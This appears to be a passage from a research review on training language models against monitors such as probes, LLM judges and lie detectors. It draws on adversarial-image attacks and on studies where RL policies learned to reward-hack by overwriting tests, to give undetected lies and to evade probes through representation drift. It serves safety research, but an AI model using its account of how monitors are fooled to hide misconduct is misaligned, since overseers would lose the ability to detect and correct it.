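In the same year, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, gave the problem a definition. Write L for a classifier's true adversarial risk, which is its average loss when every picture has undergone the worst change within the limit. Nobody can compute L for a large network, so researchers run some attack f and measure the average loss on the pictures that f produces, written L̂(f). The classifier's obscurity to that attack is the difference:

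obscurity(f) = L − L̂(f)

If a wrong label counts as a loss of 1 and a right one as 0, both terms are error rates. No attack can cause more errors than the worst possible change to each input, so the measured risk is never above the true risk. A low error rate under attack may mean that the classifier makes few mistakes or that the attack fails to find them. A stronger attack brings the measured risk closer to the true risk, and the increase over the weaker attack's result is a minimum for the obscurity.

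To find stronger attacks, Uesato and colleagues used a gradient-free search based on finite differences. The program picks a random direction, which is a choice to brighten or darken each pixel, and moves the picture slightly along that direction and slightly the opposite way. The classifier then scores both versions. If the correct class leads by 2.10 in one version and 2.04 in the other, moving toward the second helps the attack. Averaging such comparisons over many random directions gives an estimate of the gradient from the classifier's scores alone.

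Gradient-free search was responsible for only some of their results, as the last column shows.

| Defence | Accuracy under the earlier attack | Accuracy under the stronger attack | What the stronger attack used |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend | 75% | under 10% | scores only |
| JPEG compression | 15% | 0% | scores only |
| Random resizing and padding | 36% | under 1% | gradients averaged over the randomness |
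| Denoising network | 75% | 0% | ordinary gradients |
| Adversarial training | 47% | 47% (no improvement found) | scores only |

The PixelDefend and JPEG rows matter most for black-box pressure. In both, a search with no access to derivatives found mistakes that gradient-based attacks had missed. The denoising network had good gradients, but the more than 100 attacks it beat to win a competition took no account of it, and its designers then tested it with pictures made to fool the undefended classifier. On adversarial training, the gradient-free search did slightly worse than ordinary gradients, leaving 51% accuracy. It succeeded where they failed on only 0.2% of pictures. These results are some evidence that the 47% figure was real.

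Uesato and colleagues also conclude that a developer who makes a classifier non-differentiable gives up the best tool for repairing it, while a patient attacker can still find its mistakes. Adversarial training needs a fast way to find those mistakes, and gradient-free search is orders of magnitude slower than gradient search. The same conclusion applies to anyone who builds a monitor.

### Attacks that see only scores or labels

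Uesato and colleagues had full access to the classifiers they tested. Other researchers studied how well query-based attacks work, where the attacker sees only the classifier's outputs. These outputs are class probabilities in a score-based attack and just the chosen class in a label-only attack.

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, tested how an attack's success rate and query count depend on how much of its output a classifier reveals. They tried to make a standard classifier of everyday pictures assign a randomly chosen wrong class, changing no pixel by more than 5% of its range. When the classifier returned the probability of every class, the attack succeeded on 99.2% of pictures and took a median of 11,550 queries. When it returned only the top class and its score, the attack succeeded on 93.6% and took 49,624.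 When it returned only the top label, the attack succeeded on 90% and took about 2.7 million.

The first figure is surprisingly low for a picture of 299 by 299 pixels in three colours, which contains 268,203 numbers. Changing those numbers one at a time would take hundreds of thousands of queries to estimate a single gradient. Ilyas and colleagues instead sampled random variations of the whole picture and moved towards those that scored well. Their formula multiplies each variation's score by the derivative of its log-probability, as the policy gradient does for a model's answers.

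The number of queries an attack needs varies widely with the method, the picture and the attacker's goal. According to *BO-DBA* (2021), an early label-only attack needed millions of queries, while some later score-based ones fooled classifiers of everyday pictures with fewer than a thousand. For small pictures of digits, the attacks listed in *Back in Black* (2021) averaged roughly 100 to 5,000 queries. *Blacklight* (2020), which proposes a defence against such attacks, says they often need thousands of queries for one picture and often have a 100% success rate.

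An attacker who already has a similar classifier, or substitute, needs to learn much less from querying the real one. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) compared 29 query-based attacks and 30 transfer attacks, which make adversarial examples on one model and use them against another without querying it. The best query-based methods also used a substitute's gradients to guide their search, both when they could see the target's scores and when they could see only its labels.

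### Warning signs, and what passing them proves

Athalye and colleagues list five signs that a defence may be masking its gradients:

- One-step attacks work better than attacks that take many steps.
- Attacks without access to the gradient work better than attacks with it.
- Attacks fail on some pictures even when there is no limit on how much they can change.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where a gradient attack finds none.
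- Raising the limit on the change doesn't raise the success rate.

With each sign, an attacker does no better, or even worse, despite an apparent advantage. The encoding of brightness values as ones and zeros showed the second sign in its designers' own results. Their direct attack left the classifier 80% accurate, but pictures made to fool a different classifier lowered its accuracy to 67%.

Athalye and colleagues warned that the list might not cover every case, but other researchers began to treat a clean result as proof that a defence was sound. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) gave as a counterexample a defence that adds random noise inside the network and that had passed all five checks in its original evaluation. In one comparison on images from 100 classes, an adversarially trained network without noise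 kept 50.9% accuracy under a ten-step gradient attack, and the same design with noise kept 60.6%. When the attack averaged its gradients over 25 draws of the noise, the noisy network's accuracy fell to 44.5%, so adding noise had weakened the network.

The checklist missed this because it compares attacks with one another. If every gradient attack relies on a single random draw, all of them are weaker than they should be, but they can still rank in the expected order. A sign of masking is good evidence that something is wrong, but a defense may mask its gradients without showing any of the signs the checklist looks for.

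The accepted standard is now an adaptive attack, designed with full knowledge of the finished defence, which can distinguish real robustness from masking. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested defences that compress and reconstruct pictures, and found that one collapsed under adaptive and black-box attacks while another, which produces more realistic reconstructions, remained robust. Practice varies. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) still offers the expected ordering of attacks as evidence against masking. *DRIFT* (2025) goes further and compares its gradients with finite differences, which would expose an incorrect derivative.

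Accidental masking also still happens. The classifiers of ballot markings in *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) made such confident predictions that numerical rounding turned their gradients to zero, which made the classifiers look robust. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) finds that privacy researchers repeat the old mistake of testing defences with attacks that don't adapt to them. These defences are meant to stop attackers from reconstructing training pictures, and they change the gradients that the attacks use.

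### From pictures to monitors

A monitor whose score enters the reward is much like a classifier under a query attack. The score-only attacks are the closer comparison, because they worked without anyone having to understand the defence. The tricks that Athalye and colleagues used against particular defences are less relevant, because a person had to study each defence and design a way around it, which no one does during reinforcement learning. Randomness in a monitor shouldn't help much, since training already averages over thousands of sampled answers.

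An image attack alters a single picture, and the attacker usually starts again with the next one. Training changes a policy, so an evasion learned on one coding problem can carry over to thousands of others and remain after training ends. The closest parallel among image attacks is the substitute model, which the attacker trains on the classifier's answers about many pictures and can then use to produce new adversarial examples without querying the classifier again. The policy's task is also harder in one way, because a trick that fools the monitor on only one problem is of little use across a whole training run, whereas an image attacker can exploit a quirk of one picture.

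An image attacker also wants only to fool the classifier, whereas the monitor's penalty is only part of a policy's reward. This dilutes the pressure on the monitor, but may not protect it much. Uesato and colleagues tested a detector that flags improbable-looking pictures, the nearest thing in this literature to a monitor. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it caught 99.7% of adversarial examples from an attack that wasn't designed to evade it. They then optimised the attack for both a wrong label and a low detector score, much as a penalised reward combines the task with the monitor, and the detector caught none of the resulting examples. That attack used the detector's gradient, so the result shows that optimising for a combined goal can defeat a detector completely, but not how fast black-box pressure would do the same.

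A penalty applied in the coding runs by Wong and colleagues would use 102,400 verdicts. Going by the median query counts that Ilyas and colleagues found, that is enough for a score-based attack on about nine pictures, but less than a twentieth of what a label-only attack needed for one. It is also 16 times as many labels as Papernot and colleagues used to build a working substitute model. Athalye and colleagues argue that slowing an attack doesn't make a defence more robust, since the attacker can wait. But the developer decides when a training run stops, so if yes-or-no verdicts slow the search enough, the run may end before the policy has found a reliable evasion.

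A policy may need to search far less than an image attacker does. Random noise rarely fools an image classifier. In *PixelDefend*'s tests, it lowered an ordinary classifier's accuracy from 92% to 87% at a strength where a gradient attack lowered it to zero. In the worked example of the coding model, by contrast, 1% of answers were unflagged hacks from the start, so the first batch of 256 would contain two or three for the update to reinforce.

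The best reason to expect monitors to do better than image classifiers is that a monitored model can also earn reward honestly. An image attacker can succeed only by causing a mistake, but a coding model gains little from an unflagged hack on a problem it can reliably solve. The image results are therefore probably too pessimistic a guide to tasks the model can do, and a better guide to tasks that are too hard for it.

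All these comparisons assume that the attacker can query the monitor, which isn't possible when the monitor is withheld. The image literature has little evidence on that case, partly by design. Athalye and colleagues argue that a credible test should at least let the attacker query the classifier, so researchers have concentrated on attackers who can. The remaining evidence comes from attacks that ignored the defence, and the results are mixed. The denoising network kept 75% accuracy against pictures made to fool the undefended classifier, and the detector of improbable pictures caught nearly everything. But Athalye and colleagues found that a detector measuring how far a picture lies from its neighbours missed adversarial examples that made the original classifier confidently wrong, even though the attack ignored the detector. Transfer attacks are a further risk, because examples made to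 fool one classifier can also fool a similar one.

Non-differentiability is a poor safeguard for a monitor whose score or label feeds into training. At best, it makes evasions slower to find. If training never queries the monitor, whether it stays accurate depends on how good it was initially and how closely it resembles whatever training does reward.

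## Using a monitor's verdict as a label, a penalty or a filter

In two studies, language models trained on a monitor's verdicts but received no gradient from the monitor. In the first, the verdicts only helped to label a dataset. In the second, they lowered the reward for flagged answers or removed those answers from training. Some of the models learned to evade the monitor and others became honest, and much of the difference depended on choices that a developer controls.

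### A lie detector that only labels data

When models are trained on human preferences, people who compare answers quickly may prefer a convincing lie to an unwelcome truth, and reviewers who check the facts are expensive. A developer could pay for careful review of a small sample, train a lie detector on it, and then send the careful reviewers only the answers the detector flags. Cundy and Gleave (2025) call this arrangement SOLiD, for scalable oversight via lie detectors. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, they investigate whether it makes models honest or better at lying.

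Their dataset, DolusChat, contains 65,000 examples written by commercial language models. Each example consists of background facts for an AI assistant, including something sensitive, a user's question, a truthful answer and a deceptive answer. In one example, an entertainment app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer describes the incident and the deceptive one denies it. An answer counts as deceptive only if the background facts directly contradict it.

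The detector is a linear probe on the middle layer of the original model, usually Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. (Some runs used versions with 1 and 3 billion parameters, and showed no clear trend with size.) Cundy and Gleave trained the probe on 5% of the examples and used it to label the pairs for preference training. A simple rule stood in for the human labellers: a lie that the detector misses is worth 2 points, a truthful answer 1 point and a detected lie −1. Each label is a choice between the two answers in a pair, made at random with these odds:

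P(label favours the lie) = exp(lie's points) / (exp(lie's points) + exp(truth's points))

That gives about 73% for a missed lie and 12% for a detected one. (The original paper prints 5% for the second figure. The follow-up by Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, corrects it.)

The detector plays no further part in training, so it never scores the policy's own answers. Because the detector reads the original model's activations, the policy can't lower the score by representing the same text differently. The policy can evade the detector only by writing the kinds of lies that the detector tends to miss, and it has to learn these from labels on answers that other models wrote.

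Cundy and Gleave trained policies on these labels with two algorithms. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning, the policy writes eight answers to each prompt, a reward model trained on the labels scores them, and the update compares the scores. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses no reward model, and the policy writes no answers during training. The update makes the preferred answer in each existing pair more likely relative to the other.

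With GRPO, how honest the policy became depended sharply on the detector's recall. When recall was below about 70%, the policy lied in response to most questions (more than 85% in some runs), and the detector missed nearly all of its lies. When recall was above 90%, the policy was mostly honest. A policy trained with a detector of 57% recall lied in 93% of the answers examined, and one trained with a detector of 95% recall lied in 8%. DPO policies lied less than 25% of the time at realistic levels of recall, and their rate of lying rose only gradually as recall fell.

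### Why exploration matters

A GRPO policy that lies 93% of the time under these rewards must have learned which lies the detector misses. At 57% recall, a lie told without regard to the detector scores 0.43 × 2 − 0.57 × 1 = 0.29 points on average, while the truth scores 1. Indiscriminate lying scores higher than the truth only when recall is below one third.

The policy has to experiment to learn that. A GRPO policy samples eight answers to the same question, so training compares a lie that the reward model scores highly with one that it scores poorly. The next update makes answers like the high-scoring lie more common, and the policy then samples variations on those. DPO has one truthful and one deceptive answer per question, both fixed in advance. It is hard to tell from a single pair whether the lie was preferred because of its phrasing, its subject or chance.

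DPO does learn how often the labels favour lies overall. At 82% recall, they favour the lie in about 23% of pairs, and a DPO policy trained at that level lied 15% of the time. Cundy and Gleave interpret the gradual rise in lying under DPO as a sign that it follows the average preference in the data and mostly fails to tailor its answers to the detector.

The reward model makes the experimentation possible because it can score the policy's outputs as often as training allows, even though the detector gave its last verdict before the policy produced any. The substitute network played a similar role in the attack by Papernot and colleagues on MetaMind's classifier.

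High recall helps partly because it leaves the reward model few examples of missed lies. At 95% recall, the detector misses only one lie in twenty, which may be too few for the reward model to learn what missed lies have in common. Cundy and Gleave tested this by giving a reward model the actual points for each answer instead of the noisy choices. With this stronger reward model, GRPO produced honest policies only when the detector's recall was about 15 percentage points higher. Developers want accurate reward models for other reasons, so a detector that is good enough now may not be as the reward model improves.

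When the detector had about 70% recall, a stronger KL penalty brought lying down towards zero, while a weaker one produced policies that gave undetected lies about 90% of the time. The penalty mattered much less at 90% recall, and hardly at all for DPO. The penalty keeps the policy close to the original model, so it protects against lying only if that model is mostly honest. Cundy and Gleave doubt that developers of the largest models would accept a strong KL penalty, since current methods for training reasoning models use weaker and weaker ones.

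### Larger models and unfamiliar lies

Cundy and Gleave expected larger models to help the detector, because they represent deception more clearly, but also to help the reward model find the detector's blind spots, because they learn from fewer examples. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested this on Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, adjusting the KL penalty so that every policy moved about the same distance from its starting model. At 99% recall, the share of answers that were undetected lies fell from 34% in the smallest model to 14% in the largest.

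Both studies also tried a simpler version that skips careful review at the labelling stage and marks down every flagged answer. For 60,000 pairs and a detector with 80% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, this would save 48,600 reviews. In early tests by Cundy and Gleave, it worked about as well as the full version at 80% to 90% recall, but lying increased again above 90%. They suspect false positives were the cause. A detector that reaches very high recall also flags more truthful answers, and marking those down gives the reward model information about the detector that has nothing to do with honesty. Hollinsworth and colleagues later found that the simpler version did about as well as the full one, with no statistically significant increase in deception.

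High recall may be hard to get outside such experiments. Cundy and Gleave trained and used their detector on the same kind of data. When Hollinsworth and colleagues used detectors trained on other datasets, the false-positive rate needed to reach a given recall became impractically high. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues found in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (2026) that detectors fine-tuned on real lies from open models barely beat simple prompted judges on unfamiliar cases. A developer can therefore expect 90% recall mainly on kinds of lies that someone has already collected and labelled.

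DolusChat leaves out differences in the quality of honest answers, which matter in practice. Every truthful answer earns 1 point, so a policy can't earn more by becoming more helpful. Being able to do so in a coding task changes the incentive for misconduct.

### A penalty on every flagged answer

Wong and colleagues applied monitors to the policy's own answers throughout reinforcement learning, in the coding environment behind the running example and in two others. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, with ten random seeds per setup, which mainly changed the order of the training problems. They counted a run as hacking if, at some step, answers that exploited the loophole outnumbered correct ones, or if the model largely stopped giving correct answers.

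Without a monitor, the model hacked in all ten coding runs. In *Steering RL Training*, a pilot study from 2025, Wong, Engels and Nanda found that the untrained model hacked or tried to hack in only 0.09% of its answers. At 256 answers per step, that is about one attempt every four or five steps, which was enough for the model to find the loophole within 80 to 100 steps in the pilot runs.

The main study used two kinds of realistic monitor. One was a probe trained on general examples of deception, sycophancy and deliberate underperformance, but no coding hacks. The other was a judge, the much larger Qwen3 235B. Each flag subtracted 3.0 points from the policy's reward, as much as a correct solution adds. The policy still hacked in most runs. The model trained with the judge solved slightly more problems than it had before training, and the model trained with the probe solved slightly fewer.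 Both fell well short of a model trained in an environment without the loophole.

A policy can get past a probe in two ways. It can write hacks that the probe would have missed from the start, which Wong and colleagues call semantic evasion. Or its activations can change so that the same text scores lower than before, which is representation evasion. To separate the two, the researchers ran the probe on each answer twice, once with the original model's activations and once with the trained model's. The difference between the scores is the representation drift.

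In every run with a probe penalty, semantic evasion came first. Drift followed only after hacking had become the dominant behaviour, so it can't have enabled that change. By the end of these runs, drift averaged −0.24 on the probe's scale of 0 to 1. Wong and colleagues had expected drift mainly from training that backpropagates through the probe, based on an earlier study by Taufeeque and colleagues, but here a plain reward penalty was enough to produce it.

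The location of the drift suggests that the penalty directed it, and that it wasn't an accidental by-product of other changes to the weights. Wong and colleagues trained probes at five of the model's 36 layers but penalised only the score at layer 22. Scores fell substantially there and somewhat at layer 18, hardly changed at layer 9, and rose slightly at layers 27 and 35. The experiment doesn't establish how the penalty directed the drift.

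Drift can also damage a probe in a run that looks successful. In one run, the researchers set the probe's threshold so low that it flagged about 60% of answers at the start. The policy never took up hacking, so every flag was false. By the end, the probe flagged almost no answers, and the average drift was −0.2. On hacks collected from other runs, the probe's recall fell from 89% before this training to 48% after it, a loss that the model's answers would not have revealed. The training had reduced false alarms by changing the activations, and the same change hid real hacks.

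Wong and colleagues also trained a probe on the coding hack itself, using answers from three unmonitored runs. When they repeated those runs with the same seeds and the new probe, there was no hacking and no drift. On seven new seeds the probe still suppressed hacking, but the drift averaged −0.32, larger than with the general probe. The success on repeated runs has little practical use, because a developer would have to let each run go wrong and then pay to repeat it.

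Qwen3-4B answered without a chain of thought in all these runs, so they can't show how penalties affect written reasoning. Earlier experiments that did penalise written reasoning found that visible signs of misconduct can fade while the misconduct continues, according to a review in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (Zhou and Tao, 2026). The paper's own experiments found the same low monitor scores in runs with very different amounts of hacking.

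### Accuracy and robustness

To test how much the pattern of a monitor's mistakes matters, Wong and colleagues simulated monitors by flipping a random share of the true labels. Because these mistakes are random, no way of writing a hack makes it more likely to escape detection. The simulated monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy matched or beat realistic monitors of similar or higher accuracy at preventing hacking and preserving coding skill.

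A short calculation explains the result at 90%. A successful hack earns 0.5 for compiling and 3.0 for passing the tests, and loses 3.0 nine times out of ten:

hack: 0.5 + 3.0 − 0.9 × 3.0 = 0.8

At the point where hacking usually takes off, the model solves about 35% of problems honestly. The monitor wrongly penalises one honest attempt in ten:

honest attempt: 0.5 + 0.35 × 3.0 − 0.1 × 3.0 = 1.25

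Honest attempts earn more reward than hacks on average, but hacks earn more on hard problems. An honest attempt with no chance of success is worth only 0.2, which is less than a hack is worth. The two are worth the same at a solve rate of 20%, which is about where the model started on the training problems. A simulated monitor with 90% accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee that the model won't learn to hack. In *Steering RL Training*, one of three runs with such a monitor ended up hacking after a few early hacks escaped the penalty by chance.

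The same calculation for the realistic monitors uses their recall and false-positive rates on coding answers collected before this training.

| Monitor | Accuracy | Recall | False-positive rate | Average reward for a hack | Average reward for an honest attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 90% | 90% | 10% | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| Random errors | 70% | 70% | 30% | 1.40 | 0.65 |
| Judge (Qwen3 235B) | 86% | 67% | 3.5% | 1.48 | 1.45 |
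| General deception probe | 76% | 51% | 9.6% | 1.97 | 1.26 |

Before the policy had adapted, hacking earned much more reward than honest work under the probe and almost the same reward under the judge. Much of these monitors' accuracy comes from correctly leaving honest answers alone, which does nothing to reduce the reward for hacking. A simulated monitor that is 70% accurate catches more hacks than a judge that is 86% accurate. The comparison at equal accuracy is therefore partly a comparison of recall, and it overstates how much of the realistic monitors' failure comes from patterns in their mistakes.

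Changes in accuracy during training give better evidence of learned evasion. Wong and colleagues used four judges with the same prompt: Qwen3 235B, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1. Before training, GLM 5.1 and Qwen3 235B performed almost identically on coding answers, with accuracies of 85% and 86% and recall of 67% for both. During training, GLM 5.1 lost less accuracy than Qwen3 235B, and the model trained with it solved 19.4% of test problems, compared with 12.7% for the model trained with Qwen3 235B. More capable judges generally lost less accuracy, although only four were tested. Letting the judge reason before scoring helped Qwen3 235B but made GLM 5.1 worse.

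The most troubling result is that judges with no influence on training also became less accurate. In the first three runs with Qwen3 235B as the penalising judge, its accuracy dropped by 43%. Wong and colleagues then had the other three judges, which were withheld monitors in those runs, score the same answers. Their accuracy had dropped by 34% for DeepSeek V4 Flash, 33% for Kimi K2.5 and 30% for GLM 5.1.

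Training against one judge most likely produced hacks that were harder for all four to catch. Even without evasion, a judge that does worse on hacks than on honest answers becomes less accurate as hacks become more common, but this effect is too small to explain the drops. If every answer had been a hack of the kind in the original test set, Kimi K2.5's accuracy would have fallen only from 92% to 87%, and Qwen3 235B's from 86% to 67%. Those test hacks came from models that had trained to the end without a monitor, so the drops aren't simply due to trained models writing better hacks.

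Withholding a judge while penalising the policy with a similar one gave little protection in these runs, but it is uncertain how far this extends to other withheld monitors. With only three runs, the 95% interval for GLM 5.1 is wide, from a 12% drop to a 48% drop. All four judges were language models prompted with the same instructions, and Wong and colleagues acknowledge that stronger judges or better prompts might not share the weakness. A withheld probe, or a judge with access to different information, might also have done better.

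### Penalty size and screening

A developer who sees hacking continue under a penalty might increase the penalty. In the coding environment, where a correct solution receives 3.0 points, Wong and colleagues tried penalties of 1.5, 3.0 and 6.0 points. A larger penalty lowers the reward only for hacks that the monitor catches.

| Penalty for a flag | Hack that the monitor catches | Hack that the monitor misses | Failed honest attempt, not flagged |
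|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| 3.0 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| 6.0 | −2.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 |

With the smallest penalty, even a caught hack gets four times the reward of a failed honest attempt, so the policy can take up hacking without evading the monitor. Light or infrequent penalties did not reduce hacking, and the model still learned the hack. With the largest penalty, a caught hack is the worst outcome, but the difference in reward between a caught hack and a missed one grows to 6 points.

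The researchers measured the monitor's influence by dividing the average penalty by the rest of the reward over the first 20 steps, before hacking emerged. In runs where the monitor had more influence, the model hacked less often (a correlation of −0.65) but drifted further from the probe (a weaker correlation of −0.24). The most aggressive set-up combined the largest penalty with a sliding scale, so almost every answer lost reward in proportion to its probe score. In that set-up, 40% of runs collapsed, meaning that the model stopped trying to solve problems and produced worthless answers that the probe scored low. Only 12 of the study's 670 runs collapsed, and not all of those involved a monitor.

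Screening drops flagged answers from the update, which takes the monitor's score out of the reward, but it reinforces a missed hack almost as much as a penalty does. In the earlier group of six honest failures, one caught hack and one missed hack, the penalty gave the missed hack an advantage of +0.875. Screening removes the caught hack, so the average reward of the remaining seven answers is one seventh and the missed hack has an advantage of +0.86.

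A penalty and screening differ more when no answer in the group passes. Suppose all eight answers fail without cheating and the monitor wrongly flags two. Under a penalty, the flagged answers have an advantage of −0.75 and the others +0.25, so the update trains the policy only on the monitor's verdicts. Screening removes the flagged answers, and the remaining six have equal rewards, so the reward produces no update. Such groups are common on difficult problems, which may be why penalties produced drift and screening did not.

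The results fit this arithmetic. Screening with a probe eliminated representation drift, but the policy still learned hacks that the probe already missed. Screening with a judge was no better than a penalty. *Steering RL Training* had found a similar trade-off on a smaller scale, with three seeds and 200 steps per set-up. Penalties were better at preventing hacking, while screening with an equally accurate monitor left the model about 2.3 percentage points better at coding. A penalty discourages good code that the monitor wrongly flags, whereas screening only discards it.

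A filter can fail even when its labels are perfect. When Wong and colleagues screened with the true labels, so that no successful hack contributed to the reward update, the model still hacked in four of ten runs. They counted an answer as a hack only if it overwrote the tests and failed to solve the problem, so answers that overwrote the tests but solved the problem stayed in training and earned full reward. Those answers reinforced overwriting, and the model began to do it on problems it couldn't solve. A penalty based on the same labels would have discouraged each of those hacks. The researchers therefore recommend pairing screening with a monitor sensitive enough to catch attempted hacks as well as successful ones.

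Filtering can work better before reinforcement learning starts. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a test environment for reward hacking, a model trains on a fixed set of example solutions and then goes through reinforcement learning. Removing every hack from the examples kept hacking near zero throughout the later training, and the model still learned the task. The filter kept the model from learning to hack from the examples, whereas the coding model kept producing new near-hacks that no label covered. Like the perfect filter in the coding runs, this one relied on knowing exactly which examples were hacks.

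### Better designs in two other environments

Wong and colleagues also tested whether making the task easier would reduce hacking, as the expected-reward calculation predicts. They replaced the coding problems with a set that the model initially solved 49% of the time, instead of 20%. Without a monitor, hacking occurred in 60% of runs, down from 100%, and began about 70 steps later on average. Doubling the length of the easy runs made almost no difference, so the easier problems had not just delayed the hacking.

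They then combined these lessons in two new environments. In each, they lowered the monitor's threshold to raise its recall and replaced the hardest problems with easier ones. They also switched to a more capable judge model and used the probe for screening instead of penalties.

In the medical environment, the model answers patients' questions, and each patient suggests a diagnosis that is wrong half the time. The model gets a reward of 1.0 for agreeing with a doctor's reference answer and 0.5 for agreeing with the patient's mistake. Unmonitored training made the model more sycophantic, even though the correct answer always gets the higher reward. A probe used in the ordinary way did not help. Compared with unmonitored training, the improved probe lowered the rate of sycophantic answers by 22.4 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the loophole, but reduced performance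 by 1.2 points. The improved judge lowered the rate by 23.2 points without reducing performance.

At its new threshold, the improved medical probe caught 75% of sycophantic answers in a test set but wrongly flagged 48% of the others. That many false positives would make a monitor useless for raising alarms, but when the probe was used as a filter, they only reduced the number of answers the model learned from. The best threshold for training may therefore be much lower than the best one for detecting misconduct after release.

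In the third environment, the model writes a one-paragraph biography of a famous person. The reward combines the number of factual claims, the share of them supported by a Wikipedia article, and the quality of the writing, with the number of claims weighted double. Unmonitored training produced biographies full of invented details, and the share of supported claims fell from 23% to 11%. Neither monitor prevented this when used in the ordinary way. The improved judge reduced hacking by 86.2 percentage points, almost eliminating it, and the share of supported claims rose to 32%. Removing either the lower threshold or the more capable judge reversed much of the improvement.

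The improved probe reduced hacking in the biography task by only 9 points. It had caught 68% of hallucinations in the data used to develop it, but only about 30% of those that appeared as hacking rose sharply. Screening cannot address hallucinations that the probe misses. In this case, screening and easier subjects made the results slightly worse.

The researchers also knew what to look for when they made these improvements, because they had built the loopholes themselves. They could label every hack, and they used examples of those hacks to set the thresholds in the medical and biography tasks. A developer facing an unknown hack could still choose a stronger judge, easier problems or a more sensitive threshold, but could not directly check whether recall was high enough. A larger model might also find evasions that Qwen3-4B did not.

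## Deciding which monitors to hold back from training

A developer with several monitors can use some in training and hold back others. The coding team could put a judge of finished code into the reward and keep its chain-of-thought monitor and probe out of training altogether. Whether this division is sensible depends on how much each monitor improves the model when used in training, and on what could still detect misconduct afterwards.

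### The rule against training on inspection tools

Zvi Mowshowitz gave the strictest answer in *The Most Forbidden Technique* in March 2025. He argued that developers should train only on a model's final output, never on the method that produced it or on what they find by inspecting that method, because inspection is how they learn that the model is misbehaving. Under this rule, the reward in the coding run can include unit tests and a judge of the finished code, but not the chain-of-thought monitor or the probe.

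The essay quotes a 2022 argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. Training against a detector of bad thoughts partly favours better thoughts and partly bad thoughts that are harder to detect, so "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability". Mowshowitz expects a little pressure to make the model more honest and much more pressure to make it evasive, because giving up the hack is easier to learn than fooling the monitor. In the worked example, hacking in the penalised run likewise fell before it rose. A developer who tries the technique only briefly will therefore tend to like the results.

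One of the best arguments for holding a detector back comes from a commenter on Neel Nanda's *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026), a post that leans towards the opposite view. The commenter points out that some monitors check earlier stages of a model's processing than others. Activations produce the chain of thought, which shapes the answer. If training penalises bad answers and they disappear, a developer can check the reasoning to see whether the intention has gone too. If training penalises the reasoning, the developer can still check the activations. After training on the activations, there is no earlier stage to check, and a clean reading could come from an honest model or from one whose activations have changed to hide the misconduct.

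The commenter also thinks that AI companies adopt a useful technique unless someone has shown that it causes obfuscation, and that they should instead have to show that it doesn't before adopting it.

Training a model only on its answers can also change the reasoning and activations behind them, an effect called feedback spillover. A monitor that reads the reasoning or activations instead of the answers is therefore not automatically protected from optimization pressure.

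### The case for choosing monitor by monitor

Nanda, who works on interpretability (the study of models' internals) at Google DeepMind, argues that all training optimizes a stand-in for what developers want, such as passing unit tests for correct code or a judge's approval for a helpful answer. By convention, developers train freely on behaviour, avoid training on the chain of thought and mostly ignore activations. Nanda sees no principled reason for this convention and thinks the choice depends on factual questions that researchers haven't answered. For some purposes, activations might even be a better training target. A model's answer rarely shows whether it was honest only because it recognised a test, but a probe that reads its activations might show this.

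Nanda also points out that training tends to take the easiest route to reward, so how robust a monitor must be depends on what else scores well. The monitor has to withstand everything the policy tries if defeating it is the only way to score well. When honest work also scores well, the monitor only has to be harder to defeat than honest work is to learn. The coding results fit this, since easier problems reduced hacking even without a monitor. But honest work's advantage can be temporary, and in the worked example the missed hack eventually overtook it.

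The purpose of the training may also matter. Nanda guesses that using a probe to stop a model from adding needless error handling to its code would do little harm to later audits, but that using one to stop reward hacking might make deception in general harder to detect.

Nanda questions the need for a held-out detector because "model internals" covers many tools. If training defeats a linear probe, a non-linear probe or a probe for a different concept might still work. In February 2026, Nanda also doubted that there was much to protect, having not yet seen a trustworthy lie detector. This is a fair objection to giving up a useful training method to preserve a poor test, but it applies less to chain-of-thought monitors, which Nanda agrees are easy to use and clearly useful.

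### Which model the probe reads

A "frozen" probe can mean two things. Nanda means a probe with fixed coefficients that reads the changing activations of the model in training. Goodfire, an interpretability company, runs its probes on a frozen copy of the original model, which processes the text that the policy writes. We call the first a fixed probe and the second an original-model probe. A refreshed probe is one that the developer retrains during the run, for example every 100 steps.

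Suppose that overwriting the tests leaves a trace in a hundred separate directions in the coding model's activations. Training can defeat a fixed linear probe just by removing the trace from the direction the probe reads, and the developer can then train a new probe on the rest. If the probe is refreshed as the model trains, it finds the trace again wherever it is still readable, so training acts against one direction after another. Nanda expects refreshing to make the training more effective, but also to produce models that are hard to probe at all.

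Another commenter questions this, asking why, if a new probe could still read the representation after the model moved it once, the next move should be any more likely to make it unreadable. Nanda answers that repeatedly refreshing the probe puts much more pressure on "the property of being probeable". Neither cites an experiment, and Nanda lists it as an open question whether a new probe would work even after training on a fixed one.

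An original-model probe, like the lie detector that Cundy and Gleave used, rules out representation evasion because training doesn't update the copy of the model it reads. Semantic evasion is still possible.

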